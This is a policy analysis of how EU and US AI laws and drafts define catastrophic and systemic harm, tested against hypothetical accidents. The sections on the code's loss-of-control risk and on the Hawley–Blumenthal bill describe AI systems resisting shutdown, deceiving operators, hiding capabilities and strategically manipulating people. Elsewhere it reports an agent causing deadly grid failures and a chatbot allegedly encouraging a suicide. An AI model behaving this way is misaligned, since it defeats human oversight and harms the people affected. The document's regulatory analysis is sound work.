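The examples on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page include the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that American legislators also worried about, as well as self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself. But many of the other examples are accidents or diffuse harms.

The accidents the recital covers include "major accidents", disruptions of critical sectors and a model's capacity to control physical systems. The recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", a description that fits a poisoned water supply. It lists model reliability among the factors that influence systemic risk, so a plain error can matter even if the model never escapes or deceives anyone.

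The diffuse harms include bias and discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy, and damage to democratic processes and economic security. Legislators introduced these examples with "include, but are not limited to", which works like a very broad catch-all.

The Act's definition could cover many kinds of harm. Uuk and colleagues searched the academic literature with it in mind and sorted what they found into 13 categories of systemic risk. These include loss of control, warfare and security, but also discrimination, the economy, the environment, the concentration of power, harms to animals and to AI systems capable of suffering, and irreversible changes to human relationships. A company that took all 13 equally seriously would need to research social problems as well as do safety testing.

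### The code's legal status

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025, shows providers one way to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its safety and security chapter. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international report on AI safety.

A provider can comply with the Act without signing the code, and following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act's definition therefore still applies to a risk that the code treats lightly. In practice, though, a signatory will organise its work around the code, and a regulator would have some trouble faulting a company for following it closely.

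### The four risks that providers must always assess

The CSET summary of the code, from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four "specified" risks that providers must assess for every model with systemic risk. Three have counterparts in SB 53, but the code defines them more broadly:

- CBRN. The code covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents", whereas SB 53 covers only help with weapons. Water utilities often use chlorine, which armies have used as a weapon, so one could even argue that the poisoned water was a chemical accident of this kind. The argument is a stretch, because most of the code's wording here is about malicious people and "related weapons or materials".
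- Loss of control. This means that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. A model that pursues the wrong goal while running a power grid may not be "evading" anyone under SB 53, but its operators may well have lost the ability to direct it reliably.
- Cyber offence. The code covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables, including attacks directed by people. A gang that supervises a model while it shuts down hospitals would probably be outside SB 53 but inside this category.
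- Harmful manipulation. This is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the American statutes, and it is the only one of the four that is often a diffuse harm. Suppose a political group uses a model to hold a million private conversations with voters, each tailored to the individual voter. No single conversation does much damage, and many of the voters never realise they are being manipulated. Even if the campaign decided an election, SB 53 wouldn't cover it, because the campaign would cause no deaths and involve none of the listed crimes.

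The distortion must be "strategic" and must target somebody. If a popular chatbot mixes up two countries and gives millions of people the wrong election date, it could affect the result as much as deliberate manipulation would, but nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. The category therefore covers diffuse harms mainly when they are also misuse, or when the model itself strategically manipulates people.

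It is also hard to measure. For each of the four risks, providers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A provider can test how much a conversation with its model changes people's opinions. Estimating the effect on a whole country would be much harder, because a small shift among voters could decide an election without leaving evidence of what caused it.

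### How a provider looks for other risks

A provider that stopped at the four would break the code, which also requires it to search for further systemic risks. The code's appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, sets out the search in some detail:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from the five interests in the Act's definition, and it has to draw on a set of examples. These include major accidents, critical infrastructure, mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It must also take into account incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.
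2. The provider analyses each risk on the list. Three "essential characteristics" repeat the Act's definition, including the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six other characteristics add weight, such as whether the harm would happen quickly, would be hard to reverse or would set off other harms. The provider also considers where the risk comes from, for example bias, unreliability or people using the model for work it can't do.
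3. The provider decides which of these risks are systemic risks of this particular model.

It then adds the four specified risks and writes scenarios for every risk it has identified. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the scenarios should anticipate how a risk could arise in the real world.

Large accidents at water plants would easily get onto the list in the first step. In the second step, the provider would find several matching sources of risk, such as poor reliability and access to critical infrastructure. The harm would also be fast and, for the people who died, irreversible. The outcome of the third step is less certain, because the provider has to decide whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. A cautious provider would keep the risk on the list because only an advanced model gets to run a water plant by itself, while a less cautious one would remove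 it on the grounds that control software has always had bugs.

Bias in hiring is less likely to count as a systemic risk because it builds up slowly and weak models are biased too, though it does grow with the number of employers who use the same model. On the whole, the six additional characteristics fit sudden disasters better than gradual harms, but the code doesn't turn them into a score. A provider in doubt about the appendix is supposed to interpret it in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is.

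### What happens to a risk outside the four

If the provider decides that a further risk is systemic, it must treat that risk almost as strictly as the risk from nerve agents. It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, work out how the harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. In most cases it must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and must justify that judgment in a report to the AI Office.

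The main concession is that, for a risk outside the four, a provider can use other criteria if tiers don't suit it. A tier for biological weapons might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Discrimination has no obvious equivalent, so a provider might instead call the risk acceptable if the model rates equally qualified men and women within a certain margin of each other. The provider would then also not have to forecast when its future models will reach the next tier, because that duty applies only to risks that have tiers.

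If the provider decides that the risk is not systemic, it has to do little more than describe in its report how it looked for risks and keep records of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them. The code does not expressly require the provider to explain why it rejected each risk.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on the third step, which the provider carries out itself. The provider has a financial reason to reject borderline risks, because every risk it accepts means more work before release. The code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most model evaluations. A provider may still have to report a serious incident involving a harm it never assessed, but only after the harm has occurred.

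### What the drafters removed

The experts' first draft had a longer list of mandatory risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to November 14, 2024 and the second to December 19. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm DLA Piper, lists six risks in the November version, including large-scale discrimination. *EU's draft AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes an item on persuasion and manipulation that included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", both of which could happen without anyone intending them.

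| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control | Listed | Providers must always assess them |
| Use of models to automate AI research | Listed separately | Appears under loss of control |
| Manipulation | Includes election interference, loss of trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge | Providers must always assess it, but it covers only strategic distortion |
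| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | An example that providers draw on when they look for further risks |
| Public health | Mentioned as a possible further risk | One of the five types of risk that providers search |

The second draft divided risks into selected and additional ones. Providers had to consider the selected risks, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The additional risks in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closer to covering ordinary accidents than anything in the American statutes. They included harm from "model malfunction or bias", harm from a model's control of physical systems, and "single points of failures" where a whole system relies on a few models. California's committee staff had also warned about this last danger. The list also included surveillance, child sexual abuse material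 and intimate images made without consent.

That draft was also stricter about how providers handled the risks they identified. They had to define an unacceptable level for each risk, and the drafters proposed an indicator to check this, with a target of 100%. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped all such indicators. It also changed the status of the second group of risks from "additional" to "optional", which Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticized.

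The final code partly reverses the third draft. Providers must again look for further risks, and they must draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy. But discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. The final examples omit malfunctions and single points of failure, although "major accidents" and "critical sectors or infrastructure" cover many of the same risks. They also omit loss of trust in the media, unless a provider counts it under democratic processes or false content.

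### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft drew the strongest objections. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the drafters had left fundamental rights, bias, discrimination and privacy out of the selected risks, even though the Act includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and names the other three in Recital 110. The article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, added that specifying which risks providers must assess is one of the code's key functions. That March, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act similarly objected, in a letter to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

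In the second draft, the drafters explained that they had divided the risks into two groups so that the selected risks would be the "immediate basis" for providers' work, with room for others as these became "more defined and actionable". That is a sensible reason for leaving out a risk as vague as the oversimplification of knowledge. It is less convincing for discrimination, which courts and statisticians have been defining and measuring for decades, and which is arguably easier to test for than loss of control.

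A better defence rests on the words "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. In a statement published with the final code, the chairs called the link to the most advanced capabilities the definition's "core component" and asked the Commission to make clear that providers' duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their immediate worry was the number of companies covered. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers and expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. But the clarification they asked for would also narrow the range of harms covered, and discrimination would probably be among the first excluded.

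When the Commission published the code, its press release, which ASIS International quotes, gave "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as examples of systemic risks. But the specific dangers it went on to mention, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, came from the code's narrower list.

Some companies thought even the final code went too far. Meta refused to sign it, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and contained measures well beyond the scope of the Act. The code's list of four risks, at least, does not go beyond the Act, whose own definition of systemic risk is wider. A company that ignored the code would still have to deal with that definition.

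Judging by the AI Act's text, the critics seem to be right that fundamental rights belong in the assessment. That doesn't mean every provider must always assess discrimination, because the EU already has equality and data protection laws, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems used in hiring and other sensitive decisions. But those rules deal poorly with bias that many products inherit from the same model. An employer can check its own hiring tool, but only the provider is well placed to notice that a thousand employers are turning away the same kind of applicant. The Act describes this kind of spread along the value chain, so it is strange to let providers decide whether to assess it.

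### How providers treat the further risks

Providers have copied the code's structure into their own plans. A *Safety & Security Framework* from November 2025, which the research organisation METR keeps on its website, defines systemic risk by the same five interests as the Act. It calls the four specified risks its "primary risk categories" and adds a process for identifying others. This follows the code, but a provider could run such a process for every new model without ever adding a fifth risk.

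Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has, because the full reports go to the AI Office and providers have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The best-known incident report of 2026, which OpenAI made to the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't answer the question either, because the break-in was a cyberattack and so already belonged to one of the four.

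The AI Office could challenge a provider that keeps finding nothing, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But the office may not have enough staff to do this often. In their 2025 statement, the chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier. A small office will probably spend its time on biological weapons and cyberattacks before it looks at the use of AI in hiring.

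The AI Office does have one easy way to widen the range of risks that providers consider. Providers must take into account any relevant information it sends them when they compile their lists of risks. The office could therefore write to all of them about biased hiring tools, or about models that run water plants, without amending the code. Each provider would still decide for itself whether the risk was systemic, but it could no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

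## Proposals that define the harm more widely

Three American drafts also define the harm more widely than SB 53 does, though none of them is law. Two senators left out the severity threshold, so an incident of any size can count. The Future of Life Institute left out the list of causes and the single-incident rule. A Utah legislator kept SB 53's definition almost intact and added harm to individual children.

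### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: no minimum size

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September of that year. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The announcement, Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), complains that the risks of AI are growing "unchecked and underreported". The senators' answer is to have the government collect its own data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which are incidents that involve any of these:

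- Loss of control. The bill lists seven forms of this, including behaviour contrary to instructions, work beyond the intended scope and interference with a shutdown mechanism. Only the last form, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm.
- Weaponisation. This is a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist group or "another adversary of the United States Government" will turn the system into a weapon. The bill specifies who the attacker is but not what the weapon is, so it could cover drones as well as nerve agents. A lone poisoner with no quarrel with the government might fall outside it.
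- Critical infrastructure. A threat to its "safety or reliability" is enough, even if the lights never go out.
- Civil liberties, competition and jobs. The incident involves "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".
- Scheming. The system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.
- An attempt at any of the above.

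The poisoned water would qualify on two grounds, as a model behaving contrary to its instructions and as a threat to critical infrastructure. Neither ground would require counting deaths or asking what a hypothetical human operator had noticed. But read literally, the definition of an adverse AI incident also covers a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions.

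The item on civil liberties, competition and labour markets is the only one that clearly covers diffuse harms, but it is poorly worded. Because "and" joins the three, a developer could argue that a model must erode all three to count, which would exclude a model that put a million people out of work but did not affect civil liberties. The senators probably meant "or", since elsewhere in the bill they ask the department to evaluate threats to competition and to civil liberties separately. An erosion is also an odd kind of incident because it has no obvious date.

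A developer's duties are the same for all six items. It must take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for, which can include code, training data and model weights. It may not release a system unless it has done both. A developer that breaks these rules, for example by withholding training data, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The duties begin when the developer takes steps towards a training run, so the department could ask about a model that the developer never intends to release.

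The bill does not require the developer to prevent, plan for or report an adverse incident. The department would send developers a report on the risks it found and develop recommended safeguards, but no one would have to adopt them. The government would mainly use the long list of harms to decide what to test for. Its breadth is therefore much less alarming than it would be in SB 53, under which a company can be fined for failing to report an incident.

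Relying on testing also limits what a broad definition of harm can achieve. A tester can find out whether a model deceives its operators or can do an accountant's work, but no test in a government laboratory can show whether the labour market will erode, because that depends on what employers do after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, said such testing is "important, but it is not enough", and wants lawmakers to add reporting of adverse events. Such reports would probably be more useful than tests for the slower harms on the senators' list.

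Critics have mostly attacked the programme rather than the list. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". That overstates it, because the department gets no power to reject a model, and a developer that had taken part could release one that did badly in every test. However, the bill doesn't say what taking part involves, so officials could delay a release by insisting that it means finishing a long series of tests.

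*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, makes a more careful objection. It accepts that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight, but thinks that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is a regulatory scheme anyway, and one that would certainly grow. It also points out that the bill provides no new money. The senators clearly expect regulation to follow. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend standards, licensing requirements and a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme's tasks include developing options as drastic as nationalisation. The senators' defence is that Congress would then regulate on the basis of test results, and that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

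Hawley and Blumenthal had a better argument after the Hugging Face attack. In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, they asked for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had dismissed the need for federal rules.

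Hawley's next bill was much narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a proposal to apply the main federal anti-hacking statute to AI agents. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley defends the idea with the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill, however, holds developers liable only if they were also at fault. It covers one kind of crime and carries the threat of prison, whereas his earlier bill listed six broad kinds of incident but imposed only a government test.

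### The strict-liability bill: no list of causes

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures, and it defines the harm widely. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that they would have to pay for it even if they had been careful. The bill treats building and releasing frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that courts already apply to blasting with explosives.

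The proposal is meant to solve a problem of proof. Under ordinary negligence law, the families in the water case would have to show what the developer did wrong, but the developer holds the evidence about training and testing. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), calls this "an impossible burden". It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can neither test the model properly nor fix it.

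A catastrophic harm is any harm caused by an AI model that results in one of four things:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The full text doesn't require any particular cause. It has no list of weapons or crimes, and a developer can't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. An ordinary error therefore counts if the result is bad enough. The 70 deaths in the water case are too few for the first item, but poisoning a city's water would probably count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure item doesn't require a minimum number of victims. It is also the only item for which the draft removes the civil penalty limit of $5 million per violation.

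Whether the draft covers misuse is less certain. SB 53 requires only that the developer's work "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas this draft uses "caused" without defining it. If a terrorist made a nerve agent with a model's help, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as its first example, so the institute plainly expects such cases to count, but it would be better for a legislature using the draft to say so in the text.

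Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any 12 months. Property damage is also added up over 12 months. The summary applies this period to all four items, but in the bill itself the infrastructure item has none. For deaths, the rule compares with SB 53's as follows, leaving aside SB 53's separate requirement of a listed cause:

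| Deaths caused by one developer's models | SB 53 (more than 50 in a single incident) | Model bill (at least 100 in an event or any 12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 in one day | Enough | Too few |
| 9 a month for a year, 108 in all | Enough only if a court calls them one incident | Enough |
| 8 a month for ten years, 960 in all | Enough only if a court calls them one incident | Never enough, because any 12 months contain only about 96 |

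Because the draft drops the single-incident rule, it covers harms that accumulate, such as deaths from bad medical advice, provided that they accumulate quickly. The deaths can come from different models if one company developed or controls them. But the draft excludes discrimination, lost jobs and damage to elections at any scale. It may also exclude the fraud that took $1,500 from each of a million people, because it refers to "damage to property", while SB 53 also includes loss of property.

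Adding up small harms creates a new problem of proof in place of the one the institute wanted to remove. A widow whose husband followed a chatbot's fatal advice would not have to prove negligence, but she would have to show that the same developer's models had killed at least 99 other people within 12 months. Those people may have died in different states, and their families may not know that a model was involved. The draft doesn't require developers to report deaths, so the company might be the only one able to count them. Victims have six years from discovering an injury to sue, which gives lawyers some time to find other victims. The 12-month rule would work much better in a state that also collected incident reports.

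The draft also covers more models than SB 53. The developer must have carried out a training run that meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the model that does the harm need only work across at least two kinds of cognitive task and be capable of catastrophic harm, which would be hard to dispute after a catastrophe. A small model from a large laboratory would therefore count, and so would a research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, whatever its size. The drafters may not have intended this, because the summary says that the model itself must exceed the threshold.

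The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 imposed liability "regardless of culpability", and that description would be accurate for this draft. A developer could test its model thoroughly, warn the water utility about bad sensors and still have to pay for the poisoning. The draft would exempt the utility from liability under the new law, though not under other laws. It would also void any agreement by the utility to cover the developer's losses.

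The 12-month count makes this harsher for popular models. Suppose a billion people a year ask a model for medical advice, and it makes a fatal mistake once in ten million cases. Those 100 deaths would be enough for strict liability even if the model saved far more people, because the draft makes no allowance for lives saved.

Tsalidis answers the general objection in the bill's findings by arguing that reasonable care cannot remove the danger, that a few companies profit from it, and that the law has long made people who carry on such activities pay for harm whether or not they were careless. According to the summary, strict liability would also encourage developers to make models safe before release rather than after a disaster. This is fairly convincing for dangers that the developer controls, such as whether a model will explain nerve agents. It is less convincing for the water plant,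 because a developer may not know that its model is running a pump, whereas a blasting company chooses where and when to set off its explosives. The developer could respond to liability by charging such customers more or refusing to serve them. That might be good for water plants but less good for hospitals that would benefit from the model.

Illinois legislators considered the opposite rule in 2026. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Widening the definition of harm in a law like this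 protects the developer, because victims may be unable to sue over the harms added. Campaigners for a wider definition therefore need to check whether the law uses it to limit developers' liability.

A strict-liability law doesn't need a severity threshold. A pending New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries under the strict rules for defective products, as The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) explains. One injured user could sue even if nobody else was hurt. But the bill covers only chatbots, and providers would owe the duty to their users, so it would do little for the people who drank the water. It would also apply to small businesses with a customer-service chatbot, whereas the institute's high thresholds limit its draft to disasters and a handful of companies.

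### Utah's HB 286: child safety beside catastrophe

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote his bill in response to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Fiefia told the Utah House that OpenAI had released the chatbot early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. "This was preventable," he said, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Even if all these allegations were true, SB 53 could not have covered an individual death like this.

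The amended text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) creates the term "covered risk" for two separate things. One is catastrophic risk, defined with the same thresholds, single-incident rule, closed list and exclusions as in California's SB 53. A few details differ. For example, the Utah text counts any "assistance" with a CBRN weapon, while SB 53 requires expert-level assistance. It also specifies that Utah law determines what counts as murder or theft, which the California, New York and Illinois statutes leave open.

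The other is child safety risk, which has no minimum number of victims. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a chatbot will behave towards a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death or bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress if a human did it. The developer must operate the chatbot itself, and the chatbot must have at least a million monthly users and be likely to attract minors. The underlying model can be smaller than a frontier model, as long as the company also has a frontier model.

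Like California, Fiefia used an imagined human, but did not ask whether that person would have committed a crime. The test works better here than in the water case, because when a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to die, the conversation shows what a human in its place would have known. A court could then judge fairly easily whether that person's replies would have been reckless. Carelessness is still not enough, so a chatbot that gave a child the wrong dose of a medicine through a simple error would probably fall outside the definition.

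Under the bill, large developers would have had to publish a child protection plan as well as a public safety plan, follow both, and have outside experts assess both kinds of risk. They would have had 15 days to report an incident of either kind. The maximum fine would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death, but only if it came from a critical safety incident, so a developer that found a child in immediate danger would still have had 15 days to report it.

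The bill would also have improved the reporting of near misses. Its reportable incidents include a loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody is hurt, and any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified, although the developer would have had to judge how much the risk had increased.

A House committee voted eight to none on January 27, 2026, to recommend the bill (Hawkins, 2026). The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated February 12, is one sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gives no reasons. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them when KUER asked.

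The closest thing to a stated objection to HB 286 is a general complaint by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that a patchwork of state laws would be too burdensome for the industry. This is a weak objection to the bill, because the half on catastrophic harms nearly copied a law that the same companies already had to follow in California. The half on child safety was new, but President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws had listed child safety as an exception.

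Supporters emphasized that exception. A commentary in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of having "abruptly reneged" on a compromise with Republican states, and other Republican state lawmakers protested in a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) added that the bill created no new agency and gave private lawyers no right to sue. Fiefia was more conciliatory. He said that Utah could have both innovation and safety, and that he hoped to find "common ground" with the White House, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the supporters' best argument defended only half of the bill, because the exception for child safety did not cover a plan about nerve agents.

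The bill died without a final vote, and on March 6 the House filed it with the bills that had not passed. UPR describes the memo as coming a few days before the House set the bill aside, but FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, shows the House doing so on February 5, a week before the memo. The memo therefore can't have been what first stopped the bill. White House pressure may still have contributed, because Axios' sources said that officials had been urging Fiefia to drop the bill since about the start of February.

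Fiefia had a sensible reason to combine the two subjects. The same companies would write both plans, the same state office would receive both sets of reports, and one whistleblower rule could protect an engineer worried about either danger. But according to News From The States, other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced while HB 286 was blocked. Children might therefore have gained more from a separate bill. Illinois legislators also considered SB 3261, which required audits of both safety and child protection plans. SB 315, which Illinois enacted that summer, kept the idea of audits but covers only catastrophic risk.

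The Future of Life Institute put child safety in a separate model bill, which had a political advantage and also let the bill cover more companies. The bill counts anyone who trains, distributes or substantially modifies a chatbot or its underlying model as a developer (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Under HB 286, a small company that built a companion app on somebody else's frontier model would not have needed a child protection plan, however many children used the app.

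## Accidents that kill many people but fit no category

These laws and drafts mostly treat weapons the same way but differ on accidents. Five hypothetical events illustrate the differences. In each one, the model and its developer are big enough for every law to apply, and the developer has released the model in California, New York and the EU.

- Pathogen. A novice makes a pathogen with a model's step-by-step help and releases it, and 300 people die.
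- Power grid. A utility lets an AI agent run part of its grid unsupervised. The agent keeps overloading the lines during a heatwave, the grid fails and 55 people die.
- Chemical plant. An engineer asks a model how fast she can safely heat a reactor and follows its wrong answer. The explosion kills 60 people.
- Medical advice. A chatbot's faulty medical advice kills 5,000 people over a year, one at a time.
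- Share prices. Trading agents react to one another's sales and wipe $2 trillion off share values in an afternoon. Nobody is hurt.

No court has ruled on events like these. The answers below are the author's readings of the texts, and a lawyer could dispute many of them.

| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | EU definition and code | Strict-liability model bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
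| Pathogen, 300 deaths | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Power grid, 55 deaths | Perhaps, as manslaughter | Probably not | Perhaps the right kind of crime, but too few deaths | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, as disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Chemical plant, 60 deaths | Only through the catch-all | No | No | Perhaps, as a major accident | Probably not |
| Medical advice, 5,000 deaths | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, as a risk to public health | Yes |
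| Share prices, no deaths | Probably not | No | Only if the trading was a crime | Perhaps, as a risk to economic security | Only if it disrupts critical infrastructure |

A "yes" in the SB 53 column means the developer has to plan for the harm and report it, while a "yes" in the model bill column means the developer has to pay the victims.

### The power grid

To apply SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, a court would ask whether a human controller who overloaded the lines as the agent did would have committed a crime. The obvious candidate is manslaughter, which covers some unintentional killings.

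Section 192 of California's Penal Code treats a killing as involuntary manslaughter if it results from doing something lawful but dangerous "without due caution and circumspection". Courts read this as criminal negligence, which is close to what SB 1047 called gross negligence. A jury could convict a human controller of manslaughter for ignoring an hour of warnings that the lines were overheating, when any competent controller would have cut the load. If the agent did the same, the deaths could count under SB 1047. They would not count if the agent only misjudged the evening's demand by a few per cent. The 55 deaths would also have to amount to "mass casualties", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) never defines, unless the accident caused $500 million of damage.

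Section 125.15 of New York's Penal Law makes it manslaughter to cause a death recklessly, and section 125.10 covers criminally negligent homicide. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) refers to "gross negligence", while the state's criminal statutes generally use "criminal negligence", as does a 2023 State Senate bill about drivers who enter roadwork zones. A court would probably treat the two terms as equivalent. The original act therefore covered the right kind of conduct, but 55 deaths would not have met its threshold unless at least 45 other people were seriously injured or the damage reached $1 billion.

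SB 53 has a lower threshold, so 55 deaths are enough, but manslaughter is not on its list of crimes. The closest crime on the list is murder, and the imagined controller could be guilty of that only if she knew she was endangering lives and carried on regardless. The agent's logs might conceivably contain evidence of this, for example that it calculated that cutting power to a nursing home would kill residents and did so anyway to meet a cost target. Without such evidence, the deaths probably don't amount to any crime on the list.

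The developer might still have to report such accidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death, but the statute doesn't define loss of control. If the utility's staff tried to take over from the agent and couldn't, the developer would probably have to report the blackout, even though it never had to assess the risk of one. If the staff could have stopped the agent at any time but weren't watching, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

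In Europe, the grid failure probably fits the code's broader definition of loss of control. Providers must also report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days, according to the law firm BCLP. A blackout that ends the next morning may not be irreversible, but providers would still have to report it because of the deaths.

Tsalidis's model bill covers a grid failure most clearly, because it requires neither a crime nor a minimum number of deaths when critical infrastructure fails. But it excludes AI models designed and deployed for "a single, well-defined task" in a constrained environment. If a utility used a purpose-built grid controller instead of a general agent, the victims might therefore have no claim under the bill. A court might also have trouble applying the exception, because it uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the draft doesn't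 define.

### The plant, the patients and the share prices

The chemical plant is harder to cover than the grid because a person made the final decision. SB 1047, SB 53 and the original RAISE Act cover crimes only when the model acts with little or no human oversight, and the engineer read the advice before she followed it. SB 1047's catch-all might still apply, since sixty deaths are surely a grave harm, but a judge could decide that an honest mistake is too different from the weapons, cyberattacks and crimes listed before it. If the wrong answer came from an old manual that anyone could find online, the developer could also rely on the exclusion for public information.

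According to ALLAI, the EU code's examples include major accidents, so the provider has to consider them. The provider could still drop the risk by arguing that engineers have always followed bad advice. But an engineer is more likely to trust a model that is nearly always right, and only advanced models are. The reporting rule covers this case more clearly than the assessment rule does, because the European Commission lists incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death. Wrong advice that leads an engineer to cause a fatal explosion fits "indirectly" well.

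Under the model bill, 60 deaths are too few, so the families would have to rely on another threshold, such as a disruption of critical infrastructure. One chemical plant is not usually critical to a whole state, but it might be if it made most of the chlorine for the state's drinking water.

Faulty medical advice shows a different problem with the imagined human. Neither SB 1047's penal-code category nor the original RAISE Act has a single-incident rule, so 5,000 separate deaths can count together if the advice was grossly negligent. But if the chatbot answered a billion medical questions that year, its fatal error rate was one in 200,000, which might be better than many doctors manage. A court might find some of the fatal answers grossly negligent if it imagined a different person giving each one, but if it imagined one person giving all billion answers, it might find her unusually careful.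 Neither law specifies which person to imagine. The question doesn't arise under SB 53, because bad advice fits none of its three categories.

The fall in share prices would be hardest to cover. SB 53's list of causes does not include panic selling. The original RAISE Act's phrase "rights in money or property" could cover shares, but the act also requires a crime, and panic selling is not a crime. The model bill counts "damage to property", but a share that has lost half its price is arguably undamaged. The bill could still apply if the crash closed the stock exchange for a week, because its definition of critical infrastructure refers to the state's "economic stability". A European provider would have to consider economic security, but could point out that much simpler trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, so the risk may not be specific to advanced models.

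### Why accidents might belong on the list

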